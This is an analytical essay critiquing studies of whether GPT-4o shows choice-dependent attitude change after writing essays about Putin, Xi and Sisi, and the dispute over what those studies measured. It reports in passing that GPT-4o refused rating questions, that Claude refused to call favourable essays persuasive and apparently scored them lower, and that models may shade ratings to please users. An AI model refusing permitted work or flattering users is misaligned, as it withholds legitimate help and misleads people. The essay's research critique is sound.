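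Pilot 3 found hardly any interaction, possibly because the unfavourable ratings had little room to fall. All fifty ratings after a chosen unfavourable essay were 2, and the mean after an ordered one was 2.02, so choice could have lowered the ratings further only if GPT-4o had sometimes answered 1.

In Pilot 3, the researchers had also left on ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves notes about the user for later conversations. GPT-4o saved a memory in every control conversation with a choice and in none of those without one. The researchers deleted the memories after each chat, but the two control means still differed (2.52 and 2.94), although GPT-4o had written nothing about Putin in either condition. This makes comparisons with the control essays unreliable. The interaction of 0.12 doesn't use the control conditions, so it isn't affected unless the memory feature also behaved differently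 with and without a choice after the essays about Putin.

For Pilot 4 the researchers switched the memory off, kept the wording of Pilot 1 and replaced Putin with Xi Jinping. They ran only 20 conversations per cell because they wanted to know whether an effect as large as the first would recur. It did not recur, and the interaction of 0.175 was smaller than its standard error of about 0.19.

The researchers had two clear choice effects and two unclear ones. They considered that the first two might have been flukes, or that OpenAI might have replaced the model in the meantime. They decided to strengthen the manipulation to see whether the effect came back.

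### Five pilots with the prompt

The researchers used the acknowledgement prompt to strengthen the choice manipulation. After GPT-4o finished its essay, they thanked it and asked, "Would you agree that you just freely chose to write", followed by a description of the essay, such as a "highly positive" one about Xi. The end of the message limited the reply to ten words. In the no-choice conditions, they asked GPT-4o to acknowledge its lack of choice instead.

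Lehr and colleagues reasoned that making the choice more salient should strengthen the drive towards consistency and widen the essay gap, while making the lack of choice more salient should weaken that drive and narrow the gap. They worried about demand characteristics in other parts of the project, and from Pilot 11 onwards they told GPT-4o to ignore the earlier task and give its "true perceptions". Pilots 5 to 9 came before that instruction and had nothing to counteract any hint the prompt gave.

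Pilot 5 had 20 conversations per cell. The other four pilots had 15 conversations in each cell with an essay about a politician and 10 in each control cell (13 in Pilot 7). The third leader, in Pilot 6, was Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

| Pilot | Question | Favourable, choice | Unfavourable, choice | Favourable, no choice | Unfavourable, no choice | Choice interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
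| 5 | Xi, overall leadership | 5.50 | 3.55 | 5.125 | 4.10 | 0.925 |
| 6 | Sisi, overall leadership | 5.00 | 2.33 | 4.27 | 2.27 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Putin, positive or negative for Russia | 4.93 | 2.03 | 4.47 | 2.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Putin, leadership style | 5.17 | 2.13 | 5.10 | 2.20 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Putin, economic effectiveness | 5.33 | 3.67 | 5.20 | 4.17 | 0.63 |

In their discussion, the researchers count four of the five pilots, all but Pilot 8, as statistically significant evidence that choice mattered, but their summary table describes Pilot 7 as showing only "a trend". The two descriptions of Pilot 7 are based on different tests. GPT-4o rated Putin's effect on Russia higher after a chosen favourable essay than after an ordered one, and the difference between those two cells is significant in a t-test. (The supplement reports p < 0.0001, but t = 3.131 with 28 degrees of freedom corresponds to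 p ≈ 0.004.) The regression instead compares each essay with the control essay, and neither interaction is significant. That comparison is noisy because each control cell has 13 conversations.

The choice interaction, as defined earlier, excludes the control cells. For Pilot 7 it is 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.16, which supports the count of four. But this result is weak because its status depends on which test is used, and the pilots had no preregistered plan for choosing one.

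The significant effect in Pilot 6 may come entirely from eleven conversations with GPT-4o. After favourable essays written under choice, all fifteen ratings of Sisi were 5, "slightly good". After favourable essays that GPT-4o was ordered to write, the mean was 4.267 with a standard deviation of 0.458, which is exactly what eleven ratings of 4, neither good nor bad, and four ratings of 5 would give. The unfavourable essays did not contribute to the effect, since the ratings after them were a little higher under choice, the opposite of the prediction.

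The effect sizes in the supplement make some of these differences look bigger than they are. In Pilot 7, Cohen's d for the contrast between favourable and unfavourable essays roughly tripled, from 5.879 under no choice to 18.794 under choice, but the gap itself grew only from 2.40 to 2.90. Most of the rise in d came from GPT-4o giving nearly identical answers under choice, as Lehr and colleagues partly acknowledge. Pilot 5 had the largest interaction of all nine pilots, yet its d rose only from 3.069 to 3.552 because its answers were more spread out under choice.

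The researchers conclude that the prompt made the choice effects "larger and more consistent". The average interaction was larger in the five pilots with the prompt (0.57) than in the four without it (0.37). But the two sets of pilots mostly used different questions, and the largest interaction without the prompt (0.68, in Pilot 1) was larger than the interactions in four of the five pilots with it.

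The main experiment repeated two of the questions without the acknowledgement prompt, with 150 conversations per cell. The interaction was about 0.55 for whether Putin is good for Russia, slightly more than the 0.50 in Pilot 7. It was 0.31 for his economic policies, about half the 0.63 in Pilot 9, but Pilot 9 was so small that chance could easily account for the difference. These comparisons give little reason to think that the prompt increased the interaction, although the main experiment also differed in its instructions.

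### Two matched comparisons

In two cases the researchers asked the same question about the same leader before and after they introduced the prompt. They asked about Xi's overall leadership in Pilots 4 and 5, and about Putin's leadership style in Pilots 3 and 8.

| | Essay gap, choice | Essay gap, no choice | Choice interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, without prompt (Pilot 4) | 2.35 | 2.175 | 0.175 |
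| Xi, with prompt (Pilot 5) | 1.95 | 1.025 | 0.925 |
| Putin's style, without prompt (Pilot 3) | 3.26 | 3.14 | 0.12 |
| Putin's style, with prompt (Pilot 8) | 3.03 | 2.90 | 0.13 |

For Xi, the choice interaction rose by 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.28. Lehr and colleagues call the contrast between these two pilots "particularly striking", and chance would not usually produce a difference this large between the interactions.

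The interaction grew because the essay gap under no choice shrank by 1.15. They had predicted that the gap under choice would widen, but it shrank too, by 0.40. The biggest change in any cell was in the ratings after an ordered unfavourable essay, which rose from 3.275 (a little above "slightly bad") to 4.10 (a little above "neither good nor bad"). After an ordered favourable essay, the mean fell from 5.45 to 5.125. The control mean was 5.025, so the favourable essay had almost no effect left.

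GPT-4o acknowledged that it had been ordered to write the essay, and its ratings then followed the essay less, which is arguably half of what the researchers hoped for. According to the textbooks, people behave the same way under orders. Pilot 6 fits this pattern, since an ordered favourable essay about Sisi raised his rating by less than 0.2 over the control essay. But in Pilots 7 and 8, ordered favourable essays about Putin still raised his ratings by about one and a half points over the control essays, despite the prompt.

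The means also don't show that the prompt acted only on the no-choice side. Something else in the later procedure could have narrowed both essay gaps by the same amount, x. In that case, the prompt itself changed the gap under choice by x − 0.40 and the gap under no choice by x − 1.15. If x is 0.40, the prompt did nothing under choice and narrowed the other gap by 0.75. If x is 1.15, the prompt widened the gap under choice by 0.75, as the researchers wanted, and did nothing under no choice. The means fit both versions equally well, and in both the prompt's effects on the two gaps differ by 0.75.

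Even the 0.75 is probably too high. The researchers added the prompt because Pilot 4's result was disappointing, and that result is the baseline here. When a study with an unusually low result is repeated, the next result tends to be higher, whether or not anything new is added.

For Putin's leadership style, the prompt effect is about 0.01. The researchers infer that this question is peculiar in some way, since choice had no clear effect on its ratings even with the stronger manipulation. That may be right, and the unfavourable ratings again stayed near 2. But the standard error is about 0.20, so the data are also compatible with a prompt effect of 0.3 in either direction.

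### What else changed between the pilots

When the researchers added the acknowledgement prompt, they also added a line to the rating question encouraging GPT-4o to give fractional ratings where appropriate. GPT-4o had already given some. The mean of 3.275 in Pilot 4, for example, implies a total of 65.5 over 20 conversations, which whole numbers can't produce. Still, GPT-4o may answer 3.5 with the line where it would have rounded to 3 or 4 without it. The line could have shifted several cell means by a few tenths, and there is no reason to expect the shifts to be equal.

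Ratings also changed between Pilots 3 and 8 in the control conversations, where GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution and there was no essay about Putin for a prompt to bring back to its attention. The mean control rating of Putin's leadership style rose from 2.94 to 3.70 under no choice and from 2.52 to 3.55 under choice. The memory feature can't explain the rise under no choice, because GPT-4o had saved no memories in that cell. Whatever caused that rise could also have changed the essay gaps. The control means for Xi changed less, by 0.1 and 0.3.

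The researchers suspected that OpenAI had changed the model around the time of Pilot 3, because the memory feature suddenly behaved differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 12 August and 3 September 2024. The September version was supposed to be better at "updating memory with key parts of a conversation", which matches what the researchers noticed, if Pilot 3 ran at about that time. OpenAI said only that users tended to prefer the August version, and that it could not yet describe in detail how the responses differed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to new model based on user feedback* reports that the new model had been running since the week before the company announced it on social media. Anyone collecting data on the website that week would have switched models mid-study without knowing it.

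This suspicion affects the comparison for Putin more than the one for Xi, since Pilots 4 and 5 both came after the change and had memory off. But the researchers didn't notice until Pilots 10 and 11 another problem that affects all the early pilots. On the same day, GPT-4o could be harsher on Putin in one ChatGPT account than in another, and an account would keep its "personality" for a few days and then switch. They guessed that OpenAI was testing different versions on different users. From then on, they collected one conversation from every cell in the same account on the same day.

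How much this distorted the results of Pilots 1 to 9 depends on the order in which the researchers collected the cells. If a harsher version answered all the no-choice conversations, it would have lowered both no-choice means without changing the gap between them. If it answered mostly conversations from one cell, it would have changed the gap and therefore the interaction. The result for Sisi, where a single cell stands out, could have arisen this way.

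Another weakness is that Pilots 4 and 5 used early versions of the opening messages. The researchers eventually decided that these messages differed too much in ways other than the offer of choice, and rewrote them for later studies. The acknowledgement prompt may therefore have strengthened a contrast that wasn't purely about choice.

Nobody can rerun Pilots 5 to 9 in their original form, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The model was still available to developers at the time.

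### Pilot 12: the same conversation with and without the prompt

Pilot 12 avoids most of these problems. The researchers ran it through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to the model without the ChatGPT website. This let them branch each conversation after the essay. In one branch, the rating questions came next. In the other, the acknowledgement prompt came before them. Both branches had the same opening message, essay and rating questions, so the only planned difference was the acknowledgement prompt and GPT-4o's reply to it.

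They also split the no-choice condition in two. In the command version, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, as before. In the random-assignment version, they told it that it had been randomly assigned to write that essay. They planned 20 conversations per cell, but the reported degrees of freedom imply that three are missing from the cell with favourable essays written on command. Each conversation had four rating questions about Putin. The researchers combined the answers into one standardised score, so the gaps below are in standard deviations, not points on the 7-point scale.

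| | Essay gap without prompt | Essay gap with prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 2.153 | 2.215 | +0.06 |
| No choice, command | 1.248 | 1.275 | +0.03 |
| No choice, random assignment | 1.636 | 1.510 | −0.13 |

Choice made a clear difference both with and without the acknowledgement prompt. Compared with the command version, the choice interaction was 0.906 without the prompt and 0.940 with it, a prompt effect of 0.034. Compared with the random-assignment version, it was 0.517 without the prompt and 0.705 with it, a prompt effect of 0.188.

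The figures are too uncertain to support Lehr and colleagues' sensible suggestion that the prompt had more to add after random assignment than after a command, which makes the lack of choice obvious anyway. About two thirds of the 0.188 does come from the narrower gap after random assignment, but each prompt effect has a standard error of about 0.3 if one treats the branches as independent. The two effects also share the same choice conversations, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

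The true uncertainty may be smaller. Both branches contain the same essay, so any peculiarity of the essay affects both ratings and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The supplement analyses the two branches separately rather than analysing the differences within each conversation, which loses much of the benefit of branching.

The best comparison among the pilots, Pilot 12, found almost no prompt effect, but its margin of error was wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible. It also isn't enough to dismiss the comparison for Xi, because the conditions were different. Pilot 12 was about Putin, used four questions instead of one, and included the instruction to ignore the earlier task and give "true perceptions". The prompt itself also didn't work as intended.

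### When GPT-4o said it had no choice

GPT-4o had acknowledged its choice when asked on the website. Through the API, it often replied that it had had no choice, even when the opening message had offered one. The researchers concede that this reply had some merit, since they had steered the model towards one essay. They consider the prompted branches less meaningful because, on their theory, a model that has just denied having a choice should be less inclined towards consistency.

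This explanation for the missing effect is plausible, but it assumes that the model's reply matters more than the researcher's question. Someone could check this in the researchers' posted transcripts by comparing the essay gap after "yes" with the gap after "no". A lukewarm essay might lead to both a denial and a mild rating of Putin. Comparing each conversation's branches with and without the prompt would reveal this, because the rating would be mild in both. Lehr and colleagues don't report how many replies were denials, so it isn't clear whether there are enough of each kind to compare.

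GPT-4o's frequent denials are also evidence against the simplest version of the demand explanation, that the model agrees with whatever the questioner suggests. They are weaker evidence about its ratings, because a model can reject a suggestion about its own freedom and still give ratings closer to what the researcher seems to want.

### Refusals after an essay about statistics

The prompt's clearest effect in any of the pilots was on refusals, not attitude change. Through the API, GPT-4o often refused to rate Putin after writing about the normal distribution. In the control conversations with a choice, it refused at least one of the four questions in 12 of 20 conversations without the prompt and in all 20 with it.

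Each conversation was continued both with and without the prompt, so the two branches can be compared conversation by conversation. Without the prompt, GPT-4o answered every question in eight conversations. With the prompt, it refused at least one question in all eight. No conversation changed in the other direction. If the prompt made no difference, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. In the 20 control conversations without a choice, GPT-4o refused at least one question in every conversation in both branches, so the prompt could not increase the number of conversations with a refusal.

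The researchers call the refusals mysterious. They suspect that the website gives the model hidden instructions to be helpful and the API does not, but this wouldn't explain why the acknowledgement prompt made refusals more common. Asking GPT-4o whether it chose freely may lead it to reply that it is an AI without choices or opinions of its own, which could then make it less likely to give an opinion on a politician. That would be a form of consistency with its own reply. The transcripts might show whether the refusals follow such remarks.

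Whatever their cause, the refusals show that an acknowledgement prompt can change what a model does next, even when the acknowledged output is unrelated to the later question. They are hard to explain as compliance with the researchers' wishes, because the researchers wanted ratings. The refusals made the control data useless, which was the main reason for running the later experiments on the website.

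They also raise a doubt about the other cells. If the prompt makes GPT-4o more reluctant to judge Putin at all, it may also push the ratings it does give toward the middle of the scale. That would shrink the essay gap and could offset a widening from some other cause. The gaps hardly moved in Pilot 12, so any such offset would have to be nearly exact, but a partial one could go unnoticed in cells this small.

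### Why the results do not identify demand

Only Pilot 5 gives much reason to think that the prompt increased the choice interaction. If that increase was real, it counts against carry-over of tone as the whole explanation, because carry-over should have widened the gaps under both choice and no choice. In Pilot 5 both gaps were narrower, by very different amounts. Salience, consistency with the acknowledgement and a guess at the hypothesis remain possible explanations, since all three allow the gap under no choice to shrink.

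The researchers suspected that GPT-4o adjusted its ratings to match their presumed opinion, especially after an order. GPT-4o may have treated an order to criticise Xi as a sign that the person giving it disliked him. If that person calmly noted that GPT-4o had no say in the essay, they might seem to be running a procedure, with no particular view of Xi. GPT-4o would then adjust its rating less, and the gap under no choice would shrink. In that case the prompt increased the choice interaction by removing a demand effect, but the same cell means would also fit an account in which the prompt added a demand effect.

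Comparing Pilots 5 to 9 with Pilot 12 doesn't settle the matter either. Only Pilot 12 included the instruction to give "true perceptions", and the prompt effect was large for Xi but close to zero in Pilot 12. This difference could have arisen because the effect was due to demand and the instruction suppressed it, because the denials cancelled a salience effect, or because Pilot 5's result was due to chance.

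The researchers ran the pilots to find out whether the choice effect was real and how to produce it, so none of the pilots varied the hint separately from the reminder.

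## The main GPT-4o study and the dispute over what it measured

Lehr and colleagues left the acknowledgement prompt out of their main studies. They were fairly confident it would have produced a choice effect, but by then they had a simpler procedure that was closer to the usual experiments on people. After GPT-4o wrote the essay, they told it to disregard the essay instead of reminding it of its choice. Choice still affected the ratings in a study of 900 conversations, so the prompt can't explain that result. Other hints in the procedure might still explain it, and critics have argued that the result has nothing to do with dissonance.

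### Telling the model to disregard its essay

After GPT-4o finished its essay, the researchers thanked it and asked it to judge some of Vladimir Putin's qualities, in what they called "an unrelated task". They added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and asked for its "true perceptions" based on its broad knowledge.

They wanted to reduce demand, which they suspected was stronger after an order than after an offer of choice. If so, demand had been widening the essay gap under no choice and hiding part of the choice effect. An instruction that removed demand would then make the choice effect larger.

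They tried this in Pilots 10 and 11, which had 20 conversations per cell and no acknowledgement prompt. Of the two, only Pilot 11 included the new instruction. In both, GPT-4o answered four questions about Putin in separate branches, and the researchers combined the answers into one standardised score.

| | Essay gap, choice | Essay gap, no choice | Choice interaction | Standard error | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
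| Pilot 10, without the instruction | 2.01 | 1.75 | 0.257 | 0.140 | 0.067 |
| Pilot 11, with the instruction | 2.36 | 1.50 | 0.865 | 0.272 | 0.001 |

As the researchers had expected, the choice effect was weak without the instruction and clearer with it. They concluded that GPT-4o had been inflating its ratings to please the user, more so in the no-choice condition, and that the instruction had helped them isolate its "true" attitude change.

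### Comparing the two pilots

One interaction is significant and the other narrowly misses significance, but this doesn't show that the two differ. The researchers report no test of the difference, which is 0.61 with a standard error of about 0.31, making it borderline significant.

The two numbers are also on different scales. The researchers standardise each score by subtracting the mean of all the conversations in its pilot and dividing by their standard deviation. Pilot 11 included 40 control conversations about the normal distribution, and Pilot 10 had none. Ratings after a control essay fall near the middle, so including them lowers the standard deviation and makes every standardised difference larger. Without the controls, Pilot 11's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.17 on the published scale. Dividing by that reduces the interaction from 0.865 to about 0.74.

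A ratio avoids most of this problem because the unit cancels. The essay gap was 15 per cent wider under choice than under no choice in Pilot 10, and 58 per cent wider in Pilot 11. The increase still favours the researchers' account, but with 20 conversations per cell, a difference this large between the ratios would occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

Neither comparison shows whether the instruction did what the researchers think it did. If they are right, it should have narrowed the essay gap, in rating-scale points, under no choice and left it about the same under choice. Standardised scores can't show this, since most of the spread they divide by is the essay gap itself. Even if the instruction had halved both gaps, the standardised gaps would have barely changed. The changes in Cohen's d are a hint of the expected pattern, since it fell from 6.64 to 4.04 under choice and proportionally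 more, from 5.21 to 2.30, under no choice. But d also falls when answers become more varied, and the spread of the scores after an ordered favourable essay was twice as large in Pilot 11. The researchers have posted the raw ratings, so anyone could check the gaps in points.

The pilots were also separate runs, so a switch between versions of GPT-4o could have contributed to the difference.

If the instruction did strengthen the choice effect, it might have done so by removing demand, but the instruction is also a cue. Asking a writer to put an essay aside and say what they really think distinguishes commissioned work from honest opinion. That distinction is easier to apply to an essay written under orders, so GPT-4o might have discounted the ordered essays more because the instruction gave it a reason to, and not because demand had shaped its earlier answers. Or it might have inferred that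 the researchers were worried about the essay's influence and overcorrected, like Orne's over-honest subjects, most of all where that influence was most obvious. In either case, the gap would shrink more under no choice than under choice, which is also what the researchers' explanation predicts.

The researchers' instruction also combined three parts. It described the rating as a new task, told GPT-4o to ignore the old one, and asked for sincerity, so even a clear effect would not show which of these mattered.

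Still, GPT-4o's ratings did not simply follow explicit requests. If they had, the essay gap should have disappeared when the researchers asked the model to ignore the essay, but it stayed large in both conditions.

### The preregistered studies

Study 1 offered GPT-4o a choice in all 150 conversations. GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays about Putin, 50 unfavourable ones and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. Its mean rating of Putin's overall leadership was 4.71 after a favourable essay, 3.91 after a control essay and 3.17 after an unfavourable one. On the rating scale, 4.71 is a little below "slightly good" and 3.17 is a little above "slightly bad". The researchers collected these data in the week before they registered their plan, but say that they didn't look at them until afterwards.

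Study 2 added the no-choice conditions and collected 150 conversations in each of six cells, from 22 October to 1 November 2024. The effect of each kind of essay is measured relative to the control essay. Choice increased the effect of a favourable essay by 0.290 standard deviations (P < 0.001) and changed the effect of an unfavourable one by −0.273 (P = 0.005), pushing the ratings further down. The difference between these two figures is the choice interaction of 0.563 calculated earlier.

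The study is good evidence that the two wordings lead GPT-4o to different ratings. The sample was large, the researchers fixed their plan in advance, and they collected each set of six conversations in one account on one day. But the gap in ratings between essays was about three quarters as large under no choice as under choice. The researchers acknowledge that most of the human studies they build on don't find such a gap under no choice, and that it may reflect a second process, such as carry-over from the essay.

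The effect was also uneven across the four questions. These are the gaps in points on the 7-point scale.

| Question | Essay gap, choice | Essay gap, no choice | Choice interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 1.46 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 2.08 | 1.53 | 0.55 |
| Economic policies | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Visionary or short-sighted | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

For the question about Russia, the whole interaction came from the favourable essays, while for economic policies nearly all of it came from the unfavourable ones. The question about vision showed practically no interaction, although it had produced one of 0.52 in the second pilot. A general pull towards consistency with a chosen essay ought to produce more regular results than these, though some questions leave more room than others for answers to shift.

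The researchers' plan didn't cover what to do when GPT-4o gave a number that didn't match its words. For example, it described Putin as between "slightly" and "somewhat" bad, which is 2.5 on the scale, and then gave him 3.5. The researchers coded the words and the numbers separately and averaged the two. The choice of coding makes little difference to the main result, since both interactions are significant at about the 1 per cent level or better whichever version one uses. It matters more for a simpler comparison. Ratings were lower after a chosen unfavourable essay than after an ordered one, with P = 0.015 using the words and P = 0.069 using the numbers.

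Preregistration protects against chance and against choosing the analysis afterwards, but not against choosing the wording beforehand. The researchers picked the procedure of Pilot 11 because it had given a clear choice effect, and they say the effect takes "some experimental finesse to elicit". Their article presents Study 2 with the prediction that a machine should be indifferent to choice. They had expected this before the first pilot, but by the time they registered Study 2 they were "relatively certain" of finding an effect.

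Study 2 used the same instruction as Pilot 11 but many more conversations. The essay gap was 32 per cent wider under choice, compared with 58 per cent in Pilot 11 and 15 per cent in Pilot 10. The difference between Study 2 and Pilot 10 doesn't need explaining, because chance alone would produce one as large about one time in eight. The case that demand was stronger under no choice therefore depends heavily on Pilot 11, a small pilot whose estimate was probably too high.

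### What else differed between the two messages

Both opening messages say that the researchers are preparing materials for a future study and need an essay that presents Putin as either a good or a bad leader. The rest of the wording differs. The table shows the versions that ask for a favourable essay.

| | Choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "You can freely choose" | "you must write" |
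| Reason for wanting this side | They have a few anti-Putin essays already and need more pro-Putin ones | None |
| Final request | The case for Putin being "either a good or a bad leader" | The case for Putin being "a good leader" |
| Mentions of the wanted side alone | One | Three |
| Closing words | No further demand | "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" |

The choice and no-choice messages differ in several ways besides the freedom to choose. The choice message gives a practical, non-partisan reason for the request. The no-choice message repeats the request without giving a reason, and switches from "we" to "I" for a demand that most people would find rude.

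Some of these differences can't explain the result, because they should have had the opposite effect. The no-choice message contains more praise when it asks for praise, so carry-over from the message should have widened the gap under no choice, as should a guess at the requester's opinion. In Study 2, the gap was wider under choice. Lehr and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that simple carry-over does not predict this result.

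One remaining explanation is that a model might answer a pushy user more guardedly, which would move its ratings of Putin closer to the middle of the scale. The control conversations don't test this very well, because the researchers weren't pushing GPT-4o about Putin. When they insisted on an essay about the normal distribution, its ratings of Putin were only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than when they offered a choice. Pilot 12 is more helpful because it replaced the order with random assignment. Choice still made a difference, so the effect apparently doesn't depend on an order.

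GPT-4o might also have guessed the hypothesis, and dropping the acknowledgement prompt would not have prevented that. The researchers describe their choice message as a typical instruction in human studies of dissonance, and the message opens with a mention of a study.

### Whether the chosen essays were more persuasive

GPT-4o might have written stronger essays when given a choice, and having a stronger essay in its context window might then have led it to rate Putin more extremely. To check this, Lehr and colleagues gave all 600 Putin essays from Study 2 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Claude rated how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find the argument. The researchers had meant to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude refused to call favourable essays about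 Putin persuasive and seemed to give them lower ratings the more favourable they were.

Essays written under choice were slightly more positive than ordered ones, both when favourable (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7) and when unfavourable (1.14 against 1.04). The difference between favourable essays would tend to increase the choice effect, but it is far too small to explain it. In the study's regression, an extra point of positivity goes with a rating 0.186 standard deviations higher, so an extra 0.13 points would raise the rating by about 0.025, while the actual difference between ratings after chosen and ordered favourable essays was 0.395. The difference between unfavourable essays would tend to reduce the choice effect, because GPT-4o wrote slightly milder criticism under choice but then rated Putin more harshly. When the researchers controlled for all four of Claude's ratings, the choice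 interaction fell only from 0.563 to 0.528.

That makes a difference in overall tone or polish an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a difference in content. Claude gave nearly every essay almost the same marks, with average clarity between 6.87 and 6.97 in all four cells, so the marks can't explain much. Claude also didn't record which arguments the essays used. If GPT-4o discussed the economy more often in its chosen criticisms, for instance, that could explain why choice lowered the economic ratings after unfavourable essays but not the ratings of his effect on Russia. The essays are public, so someone could check this by counting how often each argument appears.

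### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Lehr and colleagues used "cognitive consistency" in the title of their January 2025 preprint, but changed it to "cognitive dissonance" when they published the article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that May. They kept "consistency" in the abstract, which is the safer word because it covers self-perception and other theories as well as dissonance. Cummins and colleagues criticized the use of "dissonance" in a letter to the same journal in August.

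They argued that dissonance requires the model to distinguish between text it wrote and text the user gave it. If an essay the model never wrote produces the same ratings, the model's own conduct isn't needed to explain them. To compare self-written and user-supplied essays, they repeated Study 1 three times, using the original prompts word for word and essays both for and against Putin. The first repetition used the ChatGPT website and the second used the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into one block of text, with tags marking which parts came from the model and which from the user. Ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition of all three repetitions.

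This is strong evidence that the essay gap doesn't require the model to have written the essay, but authorship could still affect the gap's size. The letter reports no test of whether the gap is about as wide after a supplied essay as after a self-written one. Even if the gaps were similar, their causes could differ. A user who pastes in 600 words of praise for Putin has given a fairly strong hint of their own opinion, so GPT-4o might follow a supplied essay out of deference to the user and its own essay out of consistency.

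*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) provides some later evidence on how these two influences compare. In its tests of moral reasoning, researchers attributed a position to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. No model moved further towards the user's position than towards one presented as its own, so deference to the user was not the stronger influence in these tests. However, the tests used newer models and moral questions, not essays about politicians.

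The bigger limitation of the letter is that Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether GPT-4o was given a choice. They repeated Study 1, where every conversation offers a choice, but not Study 2. Lehr and colleagues had already conceded that carry-over alone might explain Study 1, and had based their case on the difference that choice made in Study 2. So the two groups disagree less about the essay gap than the titles of their papers suggest.

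Cummins and colleagues do have an argument that applies to Study 2. Language models can react strongly to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, including format changes that mean nothing to a person, and replacing "you must" with "you can freely choose" is also a change of wording. They say that Lehr and colleagues offer no evidence that the choice effect is more than a reaction of this kind. This seems too quick. An arbitrary reaction could go in either direction, but the choice interaction was positive in all twelve pilots and in Study 2, across three politicians and several questions. However, the pilots all contrast much the same pair of messages, so their results may all reflect the same arbitrary reaction. Distinguishing a reaction to choice from a reaction to particular words would require a range of differently worded offers and orders, which nobody in this dispute has tried.

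### The reply, and the argument from choice to a self

Lehr and colleagues responded in the same journal. They denied treating GPT-4o as a person, pointing out that they had written of mimicry in their article. They also presented new data that they said "invalidate" the critics' claim about the evidence.

The claim is that the ratings follow the essay regardless of who wrote it. A clearly wider gap when the model is the author would count against that. It would matter more if the choice effect appeared only after essays GPT-4o had written, and not after essays the user supplied. Carry-over from the essay couldn't produce that pattern, which would link the choice effect to the model's own part in the conversation. A choice effect of the same size after a supplied essay would be a serious problem for Lehr and colleagues, because the words about choice would be changing the ratings even when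 there was no chosen act for the model to be consistent with.

Their best argument doesn't depend on new data, though. Carry-over doesn't explain why the essay's effect should grow when the model has supposedly chosen to write it. The offer of choice is also in the context window, but its presence there doesn't explain why GPT-4o's ratings should respond to it in the direction dissonance theory predicts.

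Lehr and colleagues go wrong at the next step, where they argue that if an agent's choice affects its attitudes, this "logically implies" that the agent exists, "at least as a point of cognitive reference". From this they infer "kernels" of selfhood. But a program can respond to a description of choosing without being the one who chose. A novelist can work out that a character who volunteered to defend a tyrant will end up thinking better of him than one who did it under orders, without coming to think better of the tyrant themselves. In the study by Matyas and colleagues, a language model portrayed fictional participants, and their attitudes changed too.

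Lehr and colleagues could reply that this is all they mean by a functional analog of a self. If the transcript describes someone who chose, and the model's later answers fit that description, then something is filling the role of a self, whether or not the model is conscious. This claim is hard to fault, but it is much weaker, and it would be compatible with the view that GPT-4o was reproducing the textbook account of dissonance. That may even be the more natural reading, given that the human students in the 39-laboratory replication showed no choice effect.

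### Other politicians and newer models

The Harvard Gazette reported that replications with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result. These appear to be the pilot studies, which came before the main experiments. Both pilots that found a clear choice effect for a leader other than Putin used the acknowledgement prompt, and the one pilot about Xi without the prompt didn't find a clear effect. So although the prompt can't explain the result for Putin, all the evidence that the choice effect extends to other leaders comes from conversations that contained it. The main procedure, with its instruction to give "true perceptions", has only been used with Putin.

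As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the choice experiment on a newer model. Newer models are trained differently and answer political questions differently, so it is unclear whether they would show the effect.

Text in the context window can still shift what newer models say. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 read political works by writers such as Machiavelli, Burke and Marx, and a speech by Bernie Sanders. GPT-5's shift averaged about 5 per cent over fourteen works, which is just distinguishable from zero (P = 0.026, one-sided). This experiment is closer to Cummins and colleagues' work with user-supplied essays than to Lehr and colleagues' experiments, because the models read other people's arguments and had no choice to make.

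*Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) uses "dissonance" in a second sense, for what happens when someone contradicts a position that a model has already taken. Lerman challenged models on twelve health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of its evidence, to see when a model abandons its position, keeps it or becomes more committed to it. The conflict there comes from outside the model, whereas in induced compliance it is supposed to come from something the model has just done.

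## Experiments that confront models with their own earlier answers

The dispute over GPT-4o's essays was partly about whether it matters who wrote the text a model later responds to. Other researchers have tested this with quiz questions, computer code and moral dilemmas. They let a model see its earlier answer, ask whether it is sure, or insert an answer it never gave, and then compare what it does next. Their experiments separate several things that an acknowledgement prompt does at once, though none placed such a prompt between a task and a rating.

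### The same answer under different names

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of a city, each with two possible answers. After the model answered, a second message passed on the opinion of another language model, stated how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. (The other model didn't exist. The researchers made up its opinion, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or stayed blank.)

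In half of the conversations, the transcript included Gemma's first answer. In the other half, the researchers kept a record of the answer but replaced it with "xx" in the transcript, so Gemma had to answer again without seeing it. This would not work with human subjects, who would remember their first answer. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, including in a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4o on harder questions.

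| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, blank advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, blank advice | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |

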